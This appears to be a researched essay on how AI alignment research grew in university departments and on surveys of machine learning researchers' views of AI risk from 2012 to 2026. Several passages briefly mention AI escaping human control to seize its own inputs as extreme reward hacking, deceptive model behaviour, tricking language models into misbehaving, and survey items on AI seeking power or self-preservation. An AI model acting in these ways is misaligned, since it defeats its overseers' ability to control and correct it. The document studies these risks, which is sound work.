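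Krueger moved back to Montreal in 2024, and the research organisation CIFAR gave him one of its AI chairs the next year, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. He also founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In 2026 he is on leave from the university to run it and is not accepting new students, so Montreal has gained less teaching than his appointment might suggest. He was the only professor in his Cambridge group, so when he left, the engineering department lost the person who had chosen and supervised its alignment students.

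Montreal also shows that having a senior researcher only partly explains whether a department took up alignment, since that person may work there for decades before deciding the subject is urgent. Bengio, one of the best-known computer scientists, taught there throughout Krueger's training but became a leading public voice on the dangers of AI only in 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a pause. He now divides his time between the university and LawZero, a safety non-profit.

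### New York, MIT and Carnegie Mellon

Sam Bowman had been studying neural network models of language since 2012, so the rise of large language models brought the alignment problem into a field he already knew. In 2022 he started leading the Alignment Research Group at New York University (NYU) and also began a long leave. He now leads alignment research at Anthropic. Bowman wrote on his university page that he was still advising research at NYU but not accepting new students.

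Sources disagree about who has led the NYU group since. Bowman says on his personal website that he led it from 2022 to 2024, but New York University's *NYU Alignment Research Group Joins Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA)* (2026) still names him as a leader, along with the computer scientist He He. It announces a $25,000 gift from Microsoft, a modest sum for a machine learning group. Still, when Bowman left for industry, NYU had at least one other professor to keep the group going, which Cambridge apparently lacked.

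At MIT, the department hired a specialist, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, instead of waiting for an established professor to take up alignment. Hadfield-Menell, a CHAI graduate who helped formulate assistance games, leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group in the university's computer science laboratory. One of his doctoral students, Stephen Casper, also works with the British government's AI Security Institute.

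In 2022 Carnegie Mellon recruited Vincent Conitzer, a senior professor at Duke University who had taken his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2006, to lead the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. The university let him build the lab around his existing specialism, game theory, which is the mathematics of how agents act when each one's results depend on what the others do. Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* reports gifts of $3 million from a research centre in Basel and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation in London.

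Conitzer and Oesterheld, in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain why ordinary game theory is not enough. Game theorists mostly have people in mind, and often predict that rational players will end up with a result they all dislike. Designers can build AI agents that differ from people in fundamental ways, which may offer new ways to avoid such results. Critch's programs, which cooperate after reading each other's code, are one example. But Conitzer wrote for the Future of Life Institute that researchers can no longer rely on many of their intuitions about rational choice, and he recommends starting with philosophy as well as game theory.

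### Oxford after the philosophers

Oxford has technical safety researchers in two departments. In computer science, Gal's group studies uncertainty, attempts to trick language models into misbehaving, and safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The group was recruiting a research assistant on AI safety in August 2026. In engineering, Fazl Barez leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab, which studies how neural networks work internally and looks for ways to detect deceptive behaviour, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez*.

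Many of these researchers came to AI safety through their existing work. Alessandro Abate specializes in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will behave as intended. Engineers have long needed such proofs for aircraft and critical infrastructure, and Abate told the Future of Life Institute that this background made him aware that AI needed assurance too.

Michael Osborne's career suggests that FHI also attracted some engineers. Osborne and Carl Frey produced their well-known estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs while working in a programme on future technology that FHI helped to run. Sandberg lists Osborne and his doctoral student Michael Cohen among the FHI staff whom the British parliament invited to give evidence. Cohen studied the conditions under which a machine that plans far ahead would escape human control to control its own inputs, an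 extreme form of reward hacking. He then became a postdoctoral researcher under Russell at Berkeley, according to CHAI.

Osborne now helps direct Oxford's Technical AI Governance Programme, which the Department of Engineering Science runs with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The programme studies technical questions that regulators face, such as how to monitor the use of computing power or evaluate a model without exposing private data. Philip Torr and Jakob Foerster, both machine learning researchers, are on its faculty. Like FHI, the programme funds doctoral students in other departments, and students apply directly to engineering or computer science.

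People in the same discipline as the programme's researchers now make the decisions. When the programme advertised for a *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026), it asked for a strong record at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. But the contract is for one year, with a possible second, and the governance initiative funds it, so Oxford's safety researchers still rely on short contracts and outside funding under technical hosts.

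Barez also teaches a one-week course, *AI Safety and Alignment*. In October 2025 any Oxford student could attend the lectures in the engineering building, but the practical sessions were only for doctoral students in a programme on autonomous machines. These students trained models, examined their internal workings and wrote a 1,500-word report on one way alignment can fail. Bengio and Krueger were listed as guests.

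### Stanford

In *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023), Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's student alignment group, said that the university lagged behind Berkeley, where younger professors worked on alignment. Stanford has one of the world's strongest computer science departments and is in the middle of Silicon Valley, which suggests that money and nearby companies were not enough to make a university a leader in the field.

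Open Philanthropy had given more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. Its founders were Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. Students did much of the organising on AI, and about 100 completed the alignment group's discussion courses. Mukobi planned to concentrate on students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because he worried about the group's reputation. This may have been prudent, but it would not win over a department. In 2023, seven years after Russell and Dragan taught their alignment course at Berkeley, Stanford's computer science department was preparing a regular course on the subject, to be taught by a postdoctoral fellow.

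Mukobi was one student with a particular idea of what a hub should look like, and some Stanford professors had been working on alignment for years. Open Philanthropy supported Percy Liang's research in 2017 and gave another $1.5 million for it in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. Open Philanthropy also funded a project by Clark Barrett and a student. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, in the School of Engineering, covers formal methods, control and transparency, which are established engineering subjects that a professor can pursue without taking a view on whether AI might escape human control. So Stanford had research it could apply to alignment, and money to do so, but in 2023 it still lacked a visible group like CHAI.

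The gap has since narrowed. Three Stanford professors who work on statistics, engineering and decision-making are among the first to win grants from the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute runs. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 proposals, according to Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Mukobi went to Berkeley for his doctorate. One of his supervisors there is Jacob Steinhardt, who was at Stanford when he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

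### Which explanations survive

| University | Host | Research that came first | Situation in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Engineering | Deep learning | Krueger left in 2024 |
| Montreal | Computer science and the AI institute Mila | Deep learning | Krueger on leave; Bengio also at LawZero |
| NYU | Data science, linguistics and computer science | Language models | Group active; Bowman at Anthropic |
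| MIT | Computer science laboratory | Assistance games, from Berkeley | Group active |
| Carnegie Mellon | Computer science | Game theory | Laboratory active |
| Oxford | Engineering and computer science | Verification, uncertainty, computer vision | Hiring on short contracts |
| Stanford | Engineering | Verification, control, language models | New alignment grants |

Every group in the table needed a champion, meaning a professor or senior researcher who wanted to do the work. This is partly true by definition, because a university research group has to have a leader. The idea is more useful for explaining what happened to the groups later. Cambridge was vulnerable because it relied on one person, while NYU's group kept going after its founder left.

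Most of these people came to alignment through research they were already doing. That doesn't explain why some departments built groups faster than others, since Stanford had as much relevant research as anyone. Perhaps Stanford's professors could get all the students and grants they wanted without adopting a label that many of their colleagues distrusted.

Physical distance from companies and donors mattered little. Carnegie Mellon's money came from Europe, and Stanford's location did not put it ahead. Money is harder to rule out as a cause, because donors concerned about AI risk supported most of the groups, and there is no good example of a department that built a group without their money.

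Professors in technical departments generally have a say in choosing doctoral students, so control of admissions can't explain why some of these departments took up alignment and others did not. It does help explain why technical departments could offer something that FHI and the Cambridge centres could not. Students may also start alignment work themselves. Georgia Tech's student-run safety group has more than 70 people on its training programme each semester, and its members have published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years.

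The timing is consistent with faculty having waited for suitable problems. Krueger's group began five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the groups at NYU and Carnegie Mellon began a year after his. But language models improved enormously over the same period, and donors gave much more, so the paper can't fully explain why these groups began.

Oxford and Cambridge were slower than Berkeley to build technical groups, but probably not because philosophers had already claimed the subject. NYU and Carnegie Mellon had no equivalent of FHI, and they started no earlier than Cambridge. Osborne's links with FHI and Krueger's with CSER suggest that the philosophers and their colleagues helped.

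All these departments face competition from companies. Adam Gleave, the CHAI graduate who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academic computer science is "not structured" to support the scale of frontier AI. A typical computer science doctoral student earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

### Posts that join the disciplines

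Philosophers have also found work on AI outside philosophy departments. Amanda Askell has led Anthropic's work on the character of its Claude models. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, led the report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Its safety chapter draws on Amodei and colleagues' list of problems and their example of a cleaning robot. A company can put a philosopher and an engineer on the same project without having to decide which faculty should employ them, but it also controls what they may publish.

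In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, run by the CHAI graduate Dan Hendrycks, brought a group of philosophers to San Francisco for a seven-month fellowship on the risks of advanced AI. The fellows could spend time among technical researchers without changing careers. But the centre is a non-profit and can't offer tenure, so those who wanted to stay in academia still needed a department to hire them.

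Universities have tried to solve this by giving people more than one affiliation. In Oxford's governance programme, some engineering students have a second supervisor who works on policy. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI employs philosophers, including Raphaël Millière, whom the university lists as an expert on AI safety. Conitzer is the institute's Head of Technical AI Engagement and a professor of both computer science and philosophy at Oxford, according to the institute's *Vincent Conitzer*. At Carnegie Mellon, he has his main post in computer science and a secondary affiliation in philosophy. Students apply to join his laboratory there through the computer science doctorate.

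## What machine learning researchers made of the work, 2012 to 2026

A few professors can decide whether a department takes up alignment. The views of the thousands of other people who publish on machine learning are harder to find out, and most of the evidence comes from surveys.

Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*. They emailed about 550 people, and 170 answered. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run. For the second question, respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was an existential catastrophe. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports the results.

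| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of such a machine | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Oxford conferences on general AI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

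Müller and Bostrom called the first two groups theoretical and the other two technical, but they also wrote that the vast majority of people at the Oxford conferences did technical work. Only 20 of the 170 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, compared with 107 for computer science, so the labels don't show that philosophers worried more than engineers. These attendees stood out because they thought AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence, so it is not surprising that they took its consequences seriously.

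The average across all respondents, 18%, is weak evidence of the field's views. More than two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or FHI had organised or hosted, and Müller and Bostrom wrote in the invitation that Bostrom would use the results in his book. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for answers and got three, too few to show whether the rest disagreed with those who had replied.

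In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI, challenged the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *MIT Technology Review*. Etzioni had polled fellows of AAAI, a large AI society, about when superintelligence would arrive, and argued that the experts did not consider it a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, defended Bostrom's concerns in a joint reply in the same magazine.

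A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive does not show whether the forecaster thinks it is dangerous. The most-cited researchers in the earlier survey gave 2050 as their median date for a machine that could do most jobs, and they saw only an even chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. Many of them could have told Etzioni that superintelligence was decades away, yet on average they gave existential catastrophe an 8% chance.

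### Surveys of conference authors

A better survey was already under way. In May and June 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and four colleagues invited everyone who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences to take part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported 352 replies. Three of the five authors gave FHI as an affiliation, so Oxford's philosophy faculty was helping to measure machine learning researchers' opinions as well as trying to change them.

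AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with mostly the same questions. The table combines results from the first paper, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
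| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Call Russell's problem one of the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

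The question about Russell's problem is the most direct test of the ideas that the Oxford and Berkeley centres had promoted. Respondents read a passage in which Russell explained that the danger comes from machines that are very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. His reasons were that people may fail to put all their values into the machine's objective, and that a capable machine will protect itself and gather resources, a tendency Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

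Russell added that when the result of a task depends on n variables but the objective includes only k of them, a machine optimising the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. For example, if a machine's only objective is to finish a building as quickly as possible, nothing in that objective limits the noise, the cost or the risk to the workers.

In 2016, two thirds of the machine learning researchers surveyed thought AI risk was at least a moderately important problem, and a third thought working on it was at least as valuable as working on other problems in AI. By 2022, those shares had risen to 82% and 60%. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% of respondents rated the problem harder than other problems in the field.

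The increase may not mean that many individuals changed their minds, because the field was growing fast. In 2016 the researchers contacted 1,634 authors. In 2022 they contacted 4,271, drawn from a random half of the authors at the same two conferences. The pool had therefore grown about fivefold, and many of the 2022 respondents had probably been students or in other fields six years earlier.

Support for Russell's argument did not rise further in 2023. The share of respondents who called the problem very important or among the most important fell slightly, from 58% to 54%. The 2023 survey covered four more conferences and journals, but where Grace and colleagues checked, people who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

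Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report their 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences. In the three surveys in the table, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance. AI Impacts reports a median of 2% on a similar question in the 2019 survey. The wording was different, so the lower figure does not show that researchers became less worried between 2016 and 2019.

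### How much the answers prove

Respondents could support AI safety research without worrying about extinction. The surveys defined it as research mainly intended to reduce AI's risks, and their examples included making programs easier to interpret, proving that software behaves correctly, and studying policy. Someone who cared only about reliable medical software could have asked for more of it. In 2022, 40% of respondents thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and 27% thought it was more valuable.

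Many researchers also distrusted the public debate. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. AI Impacts had asked in 2016 what the main misunderstandings were. Of the 74 respondents who described one, about 18% said that people underestimated how far away general AI was at the current rate of progress, and 15% said that people wrongly expected AI to control humans or come into conflict with them. The second answer comes close to rejecting Bostrom's conclusion.

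The 2023 respondents also rated how likely advanced AI systems were to have each of eleven traits by 2043. The median respondent considered only one of them, seeking power, less likely than not. But 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Researchers therefore found it easier to accept that a machine would misread its instructions, which they could already see in their own programs, than that it would seek power.

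The estimated probabilities of extinction are rough. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower when the question was worded differently and included examples of unlikely events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, but a respondent who writes 5% may mean only that the risk is small but real. Even so, few people would work on a bridge that engineers thought had a 5%, or even a 1%, chance of collapsing.

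A more common complaint is that people worried about AI are more likely to answer. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that respondents received $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left at the questions about extinction. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

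Her strongest evidence comes from people who said they had thought about those effects little or very little. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar permanent loss of power was also 5%. People with no interest in AI risk had little reason to answer a survey to promote it. In the 2023 results, those who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

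AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote her defence. The latest published figures in the series are therefore three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

### Do researchers know the arguments?

Someone can agree with a paragraph by Russell without having met its ideas before. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) therefore asked researchers how well they knew particular terms. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. The sample also included people he knew through LinkedIn and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the work, so it is much less representative than the AI Impacts surveys.

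| Term | Where it came from | Know it well or fairly well | Have never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Used by Russell from 2014 | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Bostrom, after Omohundro | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky | 8% | 77% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure excludes people who had only heard of it or knew only a little about it.

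Scalable oversight originated in computer science, yet the machine learning researchers surveyed knew it only about as well as instrumental convergence. This suggests that a computer science origin did not make an idea much easier for them to absorb, though the comparison covers only two terms in a small sample. Unfamiliar jargon is also common in any large field. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning.

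People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, may explain some of the correlation, since they need to know the term for their work and are more worried than other people.

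Field also tested whether researchers react differently to different arguments for AI safety. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: an excerpt from the Russell essay that AI Impacts had drawn on for its question, Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk.

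Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. The texts differed in content as well as author, and none was by a philosopher. To separate the effect of an argument from that of its author's reputation, a researcher would need to give two groups the same passage, attributed to Russell for one group and to Bostrom for the other.

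In 2022, Vael Gates, who had worked on assistance games at Berkeley, interviewed about 100 AI researchers. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred material written for their own field, which is usually by other machine learning researchers and is more technical and less philosophical. This is some direct evidence that they prefer technical authors, and it fits CHAI's decision to publish at mainstream conferences, though researchers may like an author's style without accepting the conclusion.

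### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Computer scientists who worry about AI also disagree with one another. AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as biased hiring software, while AI safety researchers are more concerned with loss of control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together.

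The researchers searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% matched only ethics terms, and 9% matched both.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In this network, 83% of the links joined people in the same category. They also counted the steps between authors, where two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. Five or fewer steps connected 17% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with about 22% when they shuffled the labels at random.

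The division between safety and ethics researchers is probably real, but some of the results are less striking than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller write that more than four in five collaborations were between people who worked exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, yet they classed 51% of the authors in their network as mixed. Safety authors had 74% of their links within their own category, and ethics authors had 68%, both below the overall figure of 83%. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have counted links between two mixed authors as links within a category, which would make the camps look more closed than they are.

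They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two camps. The figure was still 53% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration is normal for a network in which a few people write with many others, and has little to do with safety or ethics.

The study bears only indirectly on host departments. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary, not by their authors' departments, and computer scientists can work on ethics and philosophers on safety. They left out journals and books, where philosophers publish much of their work, so the study could not have included *Superintelligence* or most of FHI's early output. But it does show that sharing conferences was not enough to bring the two groups together. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge had argued against this kind of separation before most of these papers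 appeared.

### Pearl's comment and CHAI's account of itself

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA and winner of the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, gave the clearest statement that Russell's position mattered. He wrote that *Human Compatible* had made him a convert to Russell's concerns about superintelligent machines, and he contrasted Russell, as a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Pearl named none of them, but Bostrom was by then the best-known writer on the subject from outside computer science.

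We can't tell from Pearl's comment how much Russell's discipline mattered and how much his seniority did. A new lecturer in computer science would also have been an insider, but Pearl would hardly have called one a leading authority. Pearl was also praising a book, and Russell reprinted the comment in CHAI's 2020 report alongside similar ones from Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. CHAI's funding came mainly from gifts, so it had good reason to show donors that important scientists approved. It had the same reason to claim that its papers had helped to make AI safety respectable.

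Attendance at CHAI's workshops is another sign of interest. CHAI planned its tenth workshop, in June 2026, for about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers, which is large for a research centre of its size. People who accept such an invitation already think AI safety is worth several days of their time, so the number is better evidence of the field's growth than of opinion outside it.

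### A community with its own donors

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety had become a community with its own culture. Its members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and focus on the long-term future and existential risk. Web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions reinforce those ideas, and large donations support the work. If this is right, the philosophers at Oxford and the computer scientists at Berkeley belonged to one network, and the difference between their departments mattered less than it seems.

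Open Philanthropy helped pay both for the arguments about AI risk and for surveys of how researchers received them. It was the largest donor to FHI, and it also paid for CHAI's launch and the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2019 survey received money from an Open Philanthropy grant to Oxford and support from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Critics from AI ethics argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes people and funds away from work on harms that already fall mostly on marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They also describe a complaint from the other side, that engineers find it hard to turn calls for justice or inclusion into changes to a program.

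Grace answers the suspicion that donors slant the results by saying that money for such surveys is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents, to encourage people with no interest in the subject to answer. Her defence is reasonable, but it doesn't address the possibility that donors influence a field by deciding which questions researchers study.

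Other evidence limits how far the criticism applies. CFI's main grant came from a general research charity, and American government agencies helped fund some of Berkeley's central papers. People who had barely thought about the subject, and so were very unlikely to belong to the community, gave the same median estimate of extinction risk.

The distraction argument is harder to answer because it concerns what the money would otherwise have paid for. Donors worried about extinction might not have given it to research on biased software. Few of the researchers in Field's survey seemed to resent the attention to safety, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But Field did not ask whether safety work takes money from AI ethics.

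### Russell, ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

By 2023 AI risk had far better-known advocates than Bostrom. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, signed a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These events may have made the subject respectable.

Most conference authors surveyed already wanted more safety research before ChatGPT appeared. The share was 69% in the 2022 survey, which closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, and 70% in the October 2023 survey, which followed the statement on AI risk. Between the two surveys, researchers moved their forecast for AI that beats people at every task 13 years closer. ChatGPT seems to have changed when they expected powerful AI much more than how dangerous they thought it would be.

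The warnings may still have mattered in ways the surveys did not measure, for example by making it easier for people who were already worried to say so at work. They were also partly a product of the earlier research. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, is run by a former CHAI student. Bengio, who signed it in 2023, had by 2020 praised Russell's book for addressing "a fundamental challenge for humanity".

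Most of the measured change therefore happened between 2016 and 2022. In those years Berkeley's computer scientists did much of their work on the subject, and Russell published his book and revised his textbook. But FHI was also at its largest, Google and OpenAI researchers had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and language models were improving quickly. There was no survey between 2019 and 2022, so nobody can tell which of these the change followed most closely.

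By 2024 the leading voices on AI risk came mostly from technical fields. Bengio and Hinton were the first two of 25 authors on a *Science* article about managing extreme AI risks. The others included Russell, David Krueger, and Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel from Berkeley, but not Bostrom. Russell's name also appears in every version of the AI Impacts question, so its results cannot show how researchers would have judged the same argument from a philosopher. None of these surveys reports where respondents first encountered the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous.
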